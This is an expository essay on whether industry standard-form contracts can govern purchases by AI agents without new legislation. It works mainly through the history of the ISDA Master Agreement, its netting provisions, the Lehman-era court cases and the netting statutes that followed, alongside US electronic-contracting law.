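# Can industry contract standards govern AI agents without legislation?

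## What makes a private rule binding

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that acts for a person or firm, called its principal, without approval of each step. It might buy goods or negotiate a price, for example. Consumers can already shop this way. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes purchase features in OpenAI's chatbot and Perplexity's AI service, and an Amazon feature that lets customers buy other merchants' goods on Amazon's own site by passing their payment and address details to those merchants.

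When such a purchase goes wrong, some rule has to settle who bears the loss. Legislatures write such rules, but so do private bodies. Banks that trade derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate) mostly use the ISDA Master Agreement, a contract their trade association wrote. Exporters use the International Chamber of Commerce's delivery terms, the Incoterms, and shops that take credit cards follow the card networks' rulebooks. Whole markets rely on these texts and courts enforce them, though no legislature passed them.

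Companies and trade bodies have begun to draft standard-form contracts for AI agents. These are texts written in advance for many deals, which the parties use with little change. Whether they can govern agents without new legislation depends first on how a private rule becomes binding.

### Three senses of "binding"

When lawyers call an agreement binding, they usually mean that a court, or an arbitrator (a private judge whom the parties choose), will enforce it against someone who agreed to it. A lease, for example, is binding between landlord and tenant, so the landlord can sue if the tenant doesn't pay the rent on time.

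No statute obliges an amateur football club to accept the local league's rulebook, but every team the club could play belongs to the league, so a club that refuses has no fixtures. The league is a gatekeeper, a body whose permission a newcomer needs in order to take part, and this makes its rulebook binding in practice. Clubs that want to play next season may obey even a clause that no court would enforce.

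Rules that bind outsiders are rarer. Suppose a homeowner borrows against the house, the bank records the mortgage in the public land register, and the owner then sells without repaying. The buyer never signed the loan, yet the bank can still take the house. Its right to do so comes from property law and the statutes behind the register, not from the loan contract alone. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model statutes for US states to enact, relied on the same distinction in its *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999). A deed takes effect between seller and buyer without being filed, and filing protects against third parties.

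### How a private text enters a contract

A contract creates duties only for the people who agree to it, a principle that common-law lawyers call privity. Two people can often agree to give a third person a benefit, as when a life insurer promises to pay a policyholder's daughter, but they generally cannot impose a duty on a third person. If Ann and Bob agree that Carol will repaint Ann's fence, Carol has no duty to do it. So a trade association cannot bind an industry just by publishing a text; people have to include that text in a contract.

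A private rule usually becomes binding through incorporation by reference, which means making an outside text part of a contract by naming it. For example, a company hires a hall on a one-page form that says "the venue's Conditions of Hire, 2026 edition, form part of this agreement". The forty pages of conditions are now terms of the hire. Courts generally check that the wording shows an intention to include the outside text, that they can tell which text it was, and that the other side had a fair chance to see it before agreeing. They expect clearer notice of harsh or unusual terms. If the form instead refers to the conditions "as amended from time to time", it gives the venue a power to change the terms later, and courts tend to examine that power more closely.

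AI agents make the "fair chance to see it" part harder to satisfy. Patel (2026) points out in *Contracting By Agent* that a single agent purchase may involve the merchant's terms, a marketplace's terms, the payment provider's terms and delivery conditions that one of those texts incorporates by reference. In one of Patel's examples, a company's purchasing agent places a routine order after the supplier has changed its limit on liability, and no human at the company reads the new wording.

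A private rule can also enter a contract that never mentions it, through trade usage. This is a practice so regular in a trade that courts may read it into contracts made there. In *Smith v Wilson* (1832), an English court interpreting a lease of a rabbit warren accepted evidence that "a thousand" rabbits meant 1,200 in that district. US law has a similar rule in the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on sales and payments that every state has enacted in whole or large part. Clear words in the contract override a usage, and the party relying on one has to prove that people in the trade observe it regularly enough for others to expect it. That test is hard for any new standard to meet, because a text for AI agents published last year has no such record of observance, whatever its quality.

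A statute sometimes makes a private rule binding without agreement. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws gives the example of cheque clearing houses, the associations through which banks settle cheques with one another. The clearing houses write their own rules, but Article 4 of the Uniform Commercial Code, as enacted by legislatures, gives those rules the effect of agreements, even for people with an interest in a cheque who never assented to them.

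### What a contract cannot change

Mandatory law consists of the legal rules that a contract cannot override. An employee who agrees to work for less than the minimum wage can still claim the difference. Mandatory law also overrides trade usage, so a cartel's price list remains unlawful even if the whole trade has followed it for years. Parties cannot always avoid these rules by choosing another country's law. Under EU rules, a French consumer who accepts a contract under foreign law keeps the mandatory protections of French consumer law, provided the seller directed its business at France.

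Some of these rules already affect AI agents. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that companies cannot contract out of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act's protection for people who make errors in automated purchases, and that disclaimers putting all responsibility on the user may fail as unconscionable. US courts refuse to enforce terms on that ground when they are grossly one-sided and came out of an unfair process. The usual defence of online terms is that the customer had the chance to read them and clicked anyway. Patel thinks this defence weakens when an agent went through the checkout without the customer, but still expects courts to be reluctant to throw out standard terms altogether. That reluctance seems right, because the terms are no harsher when software accepts them, and voiding them all would undo most agent purchases, including the ones people were happy with.

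### When software makes the deal

In law, an agent is a person. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) gives the standard definition of agency as the authority or capacity of one person to create legal relations between a principal and third parties. That authority may be actual, if the principal granted it expressly or by implication, or ostensible, if the principal's own words or conduct led the third party to reasonably believe the agent had it.

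Software does not fit this definition. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's summary of US agency law, agent and principal must both consent to the relationship. Software cannot consent, so Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, class AI agents as tools. The English law firm Cripps, in *Artificial acceptance*, reasons that an AI system has no legal identity, so it is an instrument through which its user acts, and the terms it accepts bind the user. On either view, the contract is between the AI agent's principal and the other side. The agent itself owns nothing and cannot be sued.

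A US appeals court took the tool view in August 2026, though in a case about computer access. Amazon had sued Perplexity over a browser whose AI agent logged into customers' Amazon accounts and placed orders for them. Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, report that the Ninth Circuit called the agent "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" and found that the customer, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's servers. The ruling applied a 1986 anti-hacking law, so it does not settle any question of contract, and the judges left Amazon free to sue on its terms of service. The digital-rights group EFF quotes the judges as saying there was "little to no existing caselaw" on how to ascribe responsibility for AI agents. On August 18, Amazon petitioned for a rehearing by the full court, according to FindLaw (2026).

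Whether a court treats software as an agent or a tool matters mostly when the software does something its principal did not want. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant whose boss says only that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx when the post office would have charged $75. The boss has to reimburse the cost if the assistant reasonably believed that the instruction covered it. If the assistant had chartered a plane instead, the boss could argue that this exceeded the assistant's authority. The charter company then could not collect from the boss unless the boss had led it to believe the assistant had that authority. A tool has no authority to exceed, and according to the drafters of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, the employer of a tool is generally responsible for the results of using it. Treating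 software as a tool therefore probably leaves the principal with fewer ways to avoid liability.

When a human agent conceals the principal's existence or identity, the agent becomes a party to the contract and the seller can sue the agent. A seller cannot sue software, so a seller who cannot tell whose AI agent placed an order may have nobody to sue.

US law settled one part of this question, whether software can form a contract for its users, long before AI agents existed. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act lets "electronic agents" form a contract between their users even if no individual knew of or reviewed what the programs did or the terms that resulted. An electronic agent is a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action, or to respond to electronic records, without a person's review. The section also allows a contract between an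 electronic agent and a human being. The drafters had in mind a carmaker whose computer orders parts when certain conditions arise and a supplier whose computer confirms the order and ships. The two firms have a contract even though nobody at either one looks at the order. The drafters reasoned that the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine", so no human has to intend the particular deal.

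Section 14 is in force in nearly every state. The law firm Carter Ledyard counts 49 states and the District of Columbia that have adopted the Act, with New York relying on its own statute. Massachusetts enacted Section 14 almost word for word in *Automated transactions; contracts*. A federal law, the E-SIGN Act of 2000, has a similar rule for interstate commerce, and the UN's trade-law commission, UNCITRAL, has since offered other countries a model law on automated contracting. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that AI shopping agents can probably make binding purchases for their users.

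The drafters kept section 14 narrow. It removes the objection that no person took part, but its third paragraph leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary contract law. It also supplies no rule of attribution, meaning a rule that decides whose act an automated system's action counts as. The E-SIGN Act's own rule applies only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The drafters also assumed that software would stay within its preset programming. In 1999 they thought it conceivable that programs would one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

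Private standards have a good deal of room to govern AI agents. Where mandatory law allows, a contract between a seller and a principal can specify how much the agent may spend, which log counts as proof of an order, and who bears the loss from a mistake. But this room exists because legislatures have already provided that contracts made by machines are valid.

### Enforcing a private rule abroad

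A contract is worth little if the other side's money is in a country whose courts will not enforce the contract. Traders often deal with this by agreeing in the contract to arbitration, in which a private tribunal decides any dispute and its decision, called the award, is final.

Arbitration awards can be enforced abroad because more than 170 states have joined the New York Convention of 1958. Their courts must send parties who agreed in writing to arbitrate back to arbitration, and must enforce awards made in other countries without rehearing the case. If a Brazilian exporter wins an award in London against a Vietnamese buyer, it can ask a court in Vietnam to enforce the award against the buyer's warehouse and bank account there. The court may refuse only on a short list of grounds, such as that there was no valid agreement to arbitrate, the loser had no proper notice, the award went beyond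 what the parties submitted, or enforcement would offend the country's public policy. Courts can use the public-policy ground to uphold mandatory law.

No treaty on court judgments has comparable reach. When the United Kingdom left the European Union, English judgments lost the common European framework for recognition, and the derivatives association responded by publishing versions of its contract under French and Irish law (Klementiev, 2025, *ISDA master agreement as a source of lex mercatoria*).

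The Convention makes a rule that already binds the parties enforceable in more places, but it cannot be used against people who never agreed to arbitrate. For AI agents, the weak point is likely to be the agreement, since a principal who loses can argue that the agent's click on a page of terms was not the principal's consent to arbitration.

### Can merchants make law without a state?

In everything so far, a private rule gets its legal force from public law, whether contract law, a statute or a treaty. Some scholars deny that it needs to. In medieval Europe, merchants settled disputes among themselves by trade custom, known as *lex mercatoria*, the law merchant. In the 1960s the French scholar Berthold Goldman and the German-born English barrister Clive Schmitthoff revived the idea. They held that modern traders could again govern themselves by rules that belong to no state, and pointed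 to the standard contracts of bodies such as the London Corn Trade Association. International arbitration gave the theory a practical use, because a tribunal can decide a case by such rules if the parties want it to.

The Dutch scholar Jan Dalhuisen holds the strong form of this view today. On Dalhuisen's account professional bodies in international trade and finance can create substantive law outside any territory or state, and the derivatives association is the law-maker for the swaps market. (A swap is a derivative in which two parties exchange streams of payments.)

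Klementiev accepts that the association's contract dominates its market but denies that this makes it law. A clause in the contract chooses the law of a state, normally England or New York. When Brexit forced a redraft, the association could have dropped national law altogether, but it added two more national laws instead. Judges also treat the contract as subject to national law. When one party defaults, the other can end all their deals together and reduce them to a single sum. An English court once had to decide whether that sum was an unlawful penalty, and it applied the ordinary test from English case law. Klementiev does not reject the law merchant as such, and gives more credit to the UNIDROIT Principles, a general set of contract rules from an intergovernmental institute that parties can choose in place of any national law.

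Part of this disagreement is over the meaning of "law". Dalhuisen looks at who writes the rules that a market follows, while Klementiev looks at what a judge applies in a dispute. Klementiev's approach is the better guide for a firm that wants to know whether it will get its money. This is true even when a tribunal applies no national law, because the winner has to pursue a loser who refuses to pay through some state's courts under the New York Convention. Traders do have one sanction that needs no judge, which is to expel a member who ignores an award from their association. If the trade is closed to non-members, expulsion may hurt more than a lawsuit.

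## The ISDA Master Agreement: how swap dealers came to share one contract

Dalhuisen and Klementiev disagree about whether the ISDA Master Agreement is law, but neither doubts that it dominates its market. Golden (2020), in *ISDA and ADR*, estimates that perhaps more than 90% of privately negotiated derivatives trade on its terms. That market had a notional value of more than $550 trillion at the end of 2019. Notional value is the sum used to calculate payments, not the sum the parties stand to lose. Golden helped to write the contract, so he is not a neutral source. Still, every large swap dealer used its own form in the early 1980s, and they adopted a shared one without any legislature requiring it.

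### The backlog

The modern swap market began in 1981 with a deal between IBM and the World Bank, and interest rate swaps followed soon after. In an interest rate swap, one side pays a fixed rate on a notional sum and the other pays a floating rate. On each payment date, whoever owes more pays the difference. Traders agreed to these deals verbally and sent a confirmation. Their lawyers then spent weeks or months negotiating the full contract, because each dealer wanted to use its own.

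For its fortieth anniversary, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA, 2025) collected the memories of people who worked in the market then. Some dealers called the back office the "Document Hotel", because drafts checked in and never checked out. At an ISDA round table for the same anniversary, Patrick de Saint-Aignan of Morgan Stanley recalled trades that were documented only by a three-yard telex and might have no signed contract for another year. Carolyn Jackson, who worked at Chase Manhattan, said many deals reached the end of their term before the documents were in place. If a counterparty had failed in the meantime, the two sides would have had to argue over what they had agreed to.

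The lawyers often fought over very little. Golden, then at the New York law firm Cravath, Swaine & Moore, said people defended their own versions because they were used to them. Their firms had warned them that changing a word "might undo the magic".

### One vocabulary, then one contract

In early 1984 Tom Jasper of Salomon Brothers contacted the heads of swaps at the other US dealers. Ten firms met for a day that March at a hotel in Palm Beach, Florida, and agreed to try to write a standard form. They met again in July and October with their lawyers, and each law firm wanted to start from its own client's language. One law firm produced a combined draft, but the dealers rejected it because, in Golden's account, it looked too much like a single firm's contract.

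Cravath then took over the drafting. Golden and a colleague, Dan Cunningham, set aside the contract for the time being and wrote a set of definitions. They pulled out the terms that all the dealers' forms needed and rearranged them so much that nobody could tell whose form they were based on. These became the 26-page Code of Standard Wording, Assumptions and Provisions for Swaps, published in 1985. A dealer could keep its own contract and incorporate as many of the code's definitions as it liked. The group didn't consider who should own the copyright until the text was nearly ready, and in May 1985 it set up the association partly to hold it.

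According to ISDA, the backlog began to shrink within weeks. The founders give no figures and were speaking at a celebration four decades later, so the speed of the improvement is hard to check. The disagreement over forms is better documented. Golden cites a March 1985 trade-press article, based on interviews with the group, in which the dealers were already struggling to agree on more than a menu of options.

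It probably helped that the people drafting the agreement traded with one another. A dealer might pay the fixed rate on one swap and receive it on the next, so a form that favoured either side would have hurt the drafters about as often as it helped them. A standard for purchases by AI agents will usually have merchants on one side and consumers on the other. Because they don't switch sides in this way, whichever side drafts the standard has less reason to be even-handed.

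The full contract took two more years. A London group had begun its own draft in 1986, and when it met the New York dealers late that year, the two drafts differed widely. In 1987 the association published two forms, one for dollar interest rate swaps under New York law and one for several currencies that let the parties choose New York or English law. A new version in 1992 could cover any type of derivative, and the association revised it in 2002.

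Japan shows how the contract became binding in practice without a gatekeeper imposing it. Japanese banks had their own form for domestic clients and saw little reason to adopt a foreign one in English. But Akihiro Wani, who advised ISDA in Tokyo, recalled that American and British banks would ask them to sign the ISDA contract before trading swaps. The foreign banks already used it everywhere else, and a Japanese bank that wanted to trade with them had little choice.

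### How the documents fit together

The ISDA form is a master agreement, a contract that two parties sign once to govern all their later deals of a given kind. The printed text covers the terms common to those deals, such as what counts as a default and how a party may end the deals. The parties leave that text unchanged and put their choices and changes in an attached schedule. Each trade then needs only a confirmation giving the amount, dates and rates. The parties incorporate by reference separate booklets that define the technical terms. Where the documents conflict, the confirmation prevails over the schedule, and the schedule over the printed text.

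Golden compares the master agreement to a razor without the blades, since it does little until the parties add a booklet for their product. Keeping the booklets separate also made it easier for the standard to spread inside banks. Currency and equity traders had their own habits and distrusted the interest rate desks, so the association gave each product its own working group, which could argue about its definitions without reopening the core text.

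Under section 1(c), the master agreement and all the confirmations form a single agreement. Two banks with a thousand swaps between them therefore have one contract, which matters most if one of the banks fails.

### Damages without a judge

When one party defaults on a swap, the other would ordinarily have to prove its loss in court, which takes time and invites a dispute about what the swap was worth. The founders wanted to avoid this, and the 1985 code offered an alternative called "agreement value", which First Boston and Salomon Brothers had championed.

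Suppose B defaults on a swap with A that has three years left. A asks several leading dealers what they would charge to take B's place for those three years. If they would charge $4m on average, B owes A $4m. The dealers do not have to explain their quotes, and the parties agree in advance to accept the outcome. Lawyers call this liquidated damages, a sum or formula fixed beforehand as a reasonable estimate of the loss. The method, renamed "market quotation", became the default method in the 1987 and 1992 forms.

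Market quotation worked only if dealers were willing to quote. De Saint-Aignan had asked in 1985 what would happen "if there is no market", and in the crises of 1998 and 1999 many firms had trouble getting quotes. The 2002 form therefore replaced market quotation with a "close-out amount", which the calculating party can base on a wider range of data. That party is usually the one that did not default, so the change gave more discretion to a party with money at stake.

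Golden says that the markets often prefer certainty to justice. Under ISDA's 2000 definitions, for instance, an interest rate published on a screen became final if the publisher did not correct it within an hour, even if it contained an extra zero. A bank with thousands of trades can accept this because it can hedge against a known result, and its gains and losses from such errors will roughly even out. Someone whose AI agent books one holiday a year makes too few transactions for that to happen. A similar rule for consumer purchases would also conflict with the mandatory protections for people who make errors in automated transactions.

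### Netting and the price of capital

Close-out netting reduces all deals with a defaulting party to a single sum. Suppose B fails when it owes A $60m on one swap and A owes B $50m on another, and B's creditors recover 20% of what they are owed.

| | Without netting | With netting |
|---|---|---|
| A pays B's estate | $50m | nothing |
| A claims from B's estate | $60m | $10m |
| A recovers | $12m | $2m |
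| A loses | $48m | $8m |

Without netting, B's liquidator can demand the full $50m from A while paying A only 20 cents on the dollar for the other swap. Netting reduces A's claim to the $10m difference, which is all A has at risk.

If the recovery rate stayed at 20%, the $40m that A saves would come out of the money shared by B's other creditors, who never signed the master agreement. Netting is thus meant to bind outsiders, which a contract alone cannot reliably do. Many countries passed statutes to make netting enforceable, and the association lobbied for them.

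Netting also made banks' swap business cheaper even when no one had gone bankrupt. Regulators require banks to fund part of their risks with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which costs more than borrowing. In 1988 the Basel Committee, which coordinates banking rules between countries, set the minimum at 8% of a bank's assets weighted by risk. From the end of 1995, it let banks count netting when measuring what they could lose on derivatives. Netting cuts A's exposure to B in the example from $60m to $10m. Leaving aside the risk weights and add-ons in the real formula, A's capital requirement falls from $4.8m to $0.8m.

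Habib Motani, a lawyer who worked on the 1992 form, calls the Basel decision the catalyst that led more firms to embrace standard documents. ISDA's membership figures show no sudden jump. Membership grew by about 19% a year from 1987 to 1992, from 86 institutions to 205, and by between 12% and 13% a year from 1995 to 2000. But a bank that was already a member could still have desks using other forms, and Golden recalls banks asking many of those desks to switch so that the whole institution could get netting and the better capital treatment. Dealers probably adopted the standard at first to clear their paperwork, then extended it to the rest of their business because of the capital rule. So public regulators played a large part in spreading a private contract, though they never ordered anyone to sign it.

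### Lehman and the suspended payments

For years the plan to keep disputes away from judges seemed to be working. Joanne Braithwaite of the London School of Economics counted 78 English decisions involving ISDA documents between January 1993 and early August 2011. According to Golden, who reports the study, 60% of them came between 2009 and 2011, which is about two a year before the financial crisis and about 18 a year after it. The early cases were mostly about matters outside the contract's terms, such as whether a London council had the legal power to trade swaps. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, judges had to decide what the terms meant. The lack of earlier cases was therefore weak evidence that the drafting was clear, since hardly anyone had tested it on a failure of that size.

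Section 2(a)(iii) caused more trouble than any other clause. It makes each payment conditional on the other party having no default that "has occurred and is continuing", so that nobody has to keep paying a firm that may be unable to pay back.

Lehman's London company went into administration, a form of insolvency, on September 15, 2008, which was a default under its swaps. As ISDA (2012) describes the dispute, four companies that had used swaps with Lehman to hedge the interest on their loans declined to terminate. They were losing on the swaps, so terminating would have triggered the close-out calculation and they would have owed Lehman money. If they did nothing, section 2(a)(iii) excused them from paying for as long as Lehman was in default, and Lehman, as the defaulting party, had no right to end the deals itself. The contracts could have provided for automatic termination on insolvency,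 but the parties had not chosen that option.

Lehman's administrators sued, arguing that the suspension could last only for a reasonable time. In 2010 Mr Justice Briggs rejected this argument. He also held that the obligation to make the suspended payments ended on the swap's final payment date, so a company that waited until then would never have to pay.

Other judges had read the same form differently. Mr Justice Flaux had suggested, in a remark not needed for his decision, that the default extinguished the payment outright, and he had held that expired deals dropped out of the netting calculation. His case came from shipping, where a brokers' association had incorporated the 1992 ISDA form into its standard terms for freight derivatives, so a dispute about the form's wording affected an industry that had no part in writing it.

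ISDA had taken part in the case before Briggs, and it also obtained permission to intervene in the appeals. It told the court how the market understood the clause. The Court of Appeal decided four cases together in *Lomas and Others v JFB Firth Rixson Inc. and Others* (2012). According to Allen & Overy's *Court of Appeal rules on key provisions of the ISDA Master Agreement*, the judges held that the default suspends the payment without extinguishing it, and that the suspension has no time limit and lasts until the default ends or the deals terminate. On termination, all the deals count, including expired ones.

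ISDA claimed that the court had confirmed its position on all significant issues. Allen & Overy, which represented ISDA, also reports that the court accepted its submissions on the time limit. Both had reason to present the ruling as a victory, but the judges relied mainly on the contract's text. They reasoned that a time limit would have contradicted the words "and is continuing", and that the contract worked without one. They also interpreted a disputed cross-reference by comparing it with the wording of the 1987 form.

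The ruling led the association to publish an amendment protocol in 2014, a single text that parties can each sign to change their existing contracts at once. It let them limit how long a suspension could last. Lehman's London company turned out to be solvent, with a surplus for its shareholders, and its administrators went back to court to argue that the default would stop "continuing" once the administration ended. They won in the High Court's *Alison Grant & Ors v FR Acquisitions Corporation (Europe) Ltd & Anor* (2022). According to Clifford Chance's *Surviving insolvency UK Lehman decision on ISDA bankruptcy events of default* (2022), the payments would then revive, even though the swaps would have ended in 2010. Under Briggs's reading, the payment obligations would no longer have existed.

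### The same clause in New York

One of the four appeals in 2012 was between a Lehman company in New York, Lehman Brothers Special Financing, and the British broadcaster Carlton. Carlton had withheld a payment under section 2(a)(iii). The Lehman company argued that this broke English insolvency rules against contracts that strip assets from a bankrupt firm or upset the equal treatment of its creditors. The judges disagreed. They thought the clause was commercially sensible and found no sign of bad faith, so Carlton did not have to pay while the default lasted.

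Metavante, an American company that processed payments for banks, had tried the same thing against the same Lehman company and lost. In September 2009, a year after the collapse, a US bankruptcy judge in New York ordered Metavante to perform its swap. US bankruptcy law generally stops a party from refusing to perform a contract because the other party is bankrupt. It makes an exception for parties to swaps, who may terminate and net them, but Metavante had done neither. It had waited about a year while rates moved, and the judge held that the exception did not cover waiting. Metavante appealed but settled, so no higher court reviewed the decision.

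The New York judge held that a bankruptcy statute prevented Metavante from relying on the clause, so he did not need to disagree with the English judges about what it meant. Reed Smith's *Section 2(a)(iii) the suspense continues* (2012) is therefore imprecise in describing the result as differing interpretations of the clause in London and the United States. The standard form was the same in both countries, but mandatory law differed, and no drafting committee could have removed that difference by writing the clause better.

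### An automated order with no price limit

A later case shows how strictly an English court will hold a company to the standard form when software makes the trades. At about 9:30 on January 15, 2015, the Swiss central bank stopped capping the franc against the euro, and the exchange rate swung sharply. At 9:47 the automated system of CFH, a currency broker, sent the bank Merrill Lynch 27 orders to exchange about €20.5m for francs at the next available price. The orders had no price limit, though they could have. Merrill's system filled them almost at once, at an average of about 0.18 francs to the euro. The lowest rate that the main trading platform recognised that day was 0.85, and by the afternoon the rate was about 1.00.

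Merrill offered to change the price to 0.75. CFH accepted under protest and sued for the remaining 0.10 francs per euro, just over two million francs. It argued that Merrill's general terms made every deal "subject to" market practice, and that the practice in an extreme event was to reprice trades to the official low or cancel them. It said three other banks had done so that day.

CFH lost without a trial, and the Court of Appeal upheld that result in *CFH Clearing Ltd v Merrill Lynch International* (2020). The documents for specific trades, which were the ISDA master agreement and its confirmations, took precedence over Merrill's general terms. The judges also found the alleged practice too vague to enforce, partly because repricing and cancelling are very different remedies. They added that the ISDA documents already drew on market practice and would have let the parties provide for a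 disrupted market, so a claim that unwritten practice overrode them called for "considerable caution".

So a mature standard form can crowd out trade usage, even a usage that might have produced a fairer price. The court's treatment of the software matters just as much to anyone whose AI agent buys things. It described CFH as a sophisticated commercial party that had entered automated transactions without specifying a limit, and held it to its bargain without asking whether a person would have accepted 0.18. A consumer might get more sympathy, but a company probably would not, and it would do better to write the limit into the agent's orders than to hope a trade custom will protect it.

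### Should judges read a standard contract like a statute?

Courts normally interpret a contract by asking what its words would have meant to a reasonable person who knew what the two parties knew. That question fits poorly when neither party wrote the text. In *Contract as Statute* (2006), the American law professors Stephen Choi and Mitu Gulati argued that courts should read widely shared contracts more like legislation, looking to the text's drafters and its purpose across the market. In a passage that Golden quotes, they suggested that ISDA offered "a close approximation" of a legislature for swaps.

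English judges have moved partway towards reading the ISDA form as they would a statute. Mr Justice Briggs wrote in 2010 that courts should read it so as to serve "clarity, certainty and predictability", because so many parties rely on it, and the Court of Appeal quoted this with approval in the CFH case. In *Lomas* the judges heard from ISDA, which wrote the form, and compared the text with an earlier edition, much as they might compare an Act with the one it replaced. Their 2012 decision affected every English-law contract with the same words, which is why ISDA paid for lawyers even though its own money was not in dispute.

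The analogy is weaker when it comes to authority. A legislature answers to the people its laws affect. Ten dealers founded ISDA, which did not admit the companies that use derivatives until 1987. In later antitrust cases over credit default swaps, which work like insurance against a borrower's default, ISDA was accused of helping dealers keep rivals out. When ISDA argues in court for one reading of the contract, its argument is also more like a politician's explanation, years later, of what an Act was supposed to mean than like the record of a parliamentary debate. Courts usually give such explanations little weight. The judges in *Lomas* avoided this problem by testing ISDA's view against the contract's words. They also decided the administrators' claim for a time limit under the ordinary rule that a court adds an unwritten term only if the contract needs it.

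Courts are right to give the words of a shared contract the same meaning for everyone who signs it, because that consistency makes the contract useful. They are wrong to defer to the drafters just because they wrote it. That would let a trade body obtain through litigation terms it had failed to write down, at the expense of users who had only the text to rely on. This matters more for AI agents than for swaps, because a company or platform may write the terms and then ask the court to accept its account of what they mean.

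A contract standard is also harder to fix than a statute. A legislature that dislikes a judgment can change the law for everyone, but after *Lomas*, ISDA could only publish its 2014 protocol and invite users to sign it. Firms that preferred the old clause could keep it.

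## Where the derivatives contract needed governments

ISDA could tolerate some firms keeping the old section 2(a)(iii), but it could not be as flexible about close-out netting, which reduces all deals with a defaulting party to a single sum. Netting matters most when that party is bankrupt and run by a liquidator, who never signed the contract and works for all of the firm's creditors.

### Netting against a liquidator

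Insolvency law contains mandatory rules that could defeat netting. *The Importance of Close-Out Netting* (Mengle, 2010), by ISDA's then head of research, describes the main ones. US bankruptcy law normally overrides a clause that lets one party end a contract because the other has gone bankrupt. It also stops creditors from collecting debts or selling collateral. In many countries an administrator may also "cherry-pick" by enforcing the contracts that favour the bankrupt firm and rejecting the rest.

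These rules stop two parties from making a deal at the expense of creditors who had no say in it. Without them, any supplier with some bargaining power could negotiate a contract that got it paid before other creditors. The single-agreement clause in the ISDA form helps against cherry-picking because a liquidator who inherits one contract can't keep some swaps and reject others. But bankruptcy law, not the banks' agreement, decides whether a thousand swaps count as one contract.

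Congress settled the question for swaps in June 1990 by passing a Bankruptcy Code amendment that ISDA had proposed, according to FX Markets' *ISDA Wins In Washington Seen Spurring Swap Growth*. *Public Law 101-311* (1990) provided that a swap party's contractual right to terminate and net "shall not be stayed, avoided, or otherwise limited" under the Code. It also barred bankruptcy trustees from reclaiming most payments that the bankrupt firm had made under its swaps. Metavante later failed to qualify for this exception.

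The 1990 law protects contractual rights arising "under law merchant" or from normal business practice, even if nobody wrote them down. The merchant custom that Dalhuisen treats as independent of any state therefore appears in a federal statute. The dealers who lobbied for the law evidently did not expect custom alone to stop a bankruptcy trustee.

ISDA then wrote the Model Netting Act, a statute for other countries to copy. ISDA (2018) describes the latest edition and says governments might want such a law because bank regulators grant capital relief for netting only if it is very likely to be enforceable under local law. In a country without that certainty, banks will charge more or stay away. The Basel rule that pushed banks towards the standard contract therefore also pushed legislatures towards a standard statute.

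Mengle counted 37 jurisdictions with netting legislation in early 2010. ISDA's list, updated on May 18, 2026, shows 76 that have adopted it and 13 that are considering it. Saudi Arabia is one of the newer entries. Its central bank issued netting rules in February 2025, closely based on the 2018 model. With those rules in place, every G20 jurisdiction recognises netting, according to an ISDA announcement published by Mondo Visione, *ISDA Publishes Saudi Arabia Netting Opinions* (2025).

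Adoption can be limited. The Saudi rules apply only if the central bank supervises at least one of the parties, and Qatar's entry covers only its financial centre, which based its law on an earlier edition of the model.

A netting statute can even override a netting clause. In 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held some netting terms partly invalid, and the financial supervisor issued a general order to limit the uncertainty, according to a Milbank client alert in Global Insolvency's collection *International Swaps and Derivatives Association*. The terms were in the German banks' own master agreement. German insolvency law already provided for netting, but the agreement valued the deals by a different method from the one in the statute. The legislature amended the statute later that year.

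ISDA also tried for a treaty. In 2009 it submitted the text that became UNIDROIT's *Proposal for a Convention on the Netting of Financial Instruments*. UNIDROIT followed in 2013 with non-binding recommendations, the *Principles on the Operation of Close-Out Netting Provisions*. It addressed them to legislators and specified that, unlike its contract principles, they were not meant for private parties to choose. That makes sense, because a bank and its client cannot choose the insolvency rules that will apply to the client's other creditors.

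### How England managed without a netting act

England has never passed a general netting statute, but its courts are widely expected to enforce netting. Allen & Overy's opinion for ISDA, *Validity and Enforceability under English Law of Close-out Netting* (2017), explains why. Under the ISDA form, each payment is due only if nobody has ended the deals early. Once the solvent party ends them, that condition can never be met. A liquidator who demands the profitable payments is therefore claiming money that the bankrupt company had only a conditional right to.

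The opinion also relies on history. The London stock exchange and the commodity and metal markets had long-standing rules for closing out a failed member's contracts. Allen & Overy found only one case directly on the question, from 1936, in which the court upheld a commodity buyer's right to cancel when the seller stopped paying. But judges had dealt with many insolvencies on these markets, and the firm knew of no successful challenge to close-out itself.

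England is only a partial counterexample. Its general insolvency legislation sets off what an insolvent company owes a creditor against what the creditor owes the company, and Parliament had accepted that principle for every trade long before swaps existed. Since 2009, it has also added specific netting legislation for failing banks. English law needed no special act because it was already less hostile to netting, and New York drafters could not have reproduced that legal background in a contract.

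Although this position is settled, the opinion explaining it runs to more than 200 pages and covers 19 kinds of counterparty, from friendly societies to the Treasury.

### Who pays for netting

Roe (2011) argues in *The Derivatives Market's Payment Priorities as Financial Crisis Accelerator* that these laws went much too far and that they transfer risk rather than eliminate it. While other creditors wait, a bankrupt firm's swap counterparties can end their contracts, net them and sell the collateral they hold. They can also usually keep money and collateral they obtained just before the bankruptcy, which an ordinary creditor might have to return.

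Roe is most concerned with how creditors behave years before a failure. A creditor who expects to be paid first has less reason to check whether the other side is financially sound. In theory the remaining creditors have more reason to check, so the effects could cancel out. Roe doubts that they do, because those creditors often know little about derivatives. The largest of them is in effect the US government, which rescues the biggest firms but has no contract through which to demand better terms from them.

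One of Roe's examples is the insurer AIG, which had sold protection against losses on mortgage securities. When AIG lost its top credit rating, Goldman Sachs and others demanded large amounts of collateral. In an ordinary bankruptcy, AIG's estate could probably have reclaimed collateral handed over in the 90 days before the filing. Roe infers that Goldman would have been more careful about AIG if the estate could have reclaimed its collateral this way. That is plausible but hard to prove, and Roe admits that Goldman may not have understood the risk early enough.

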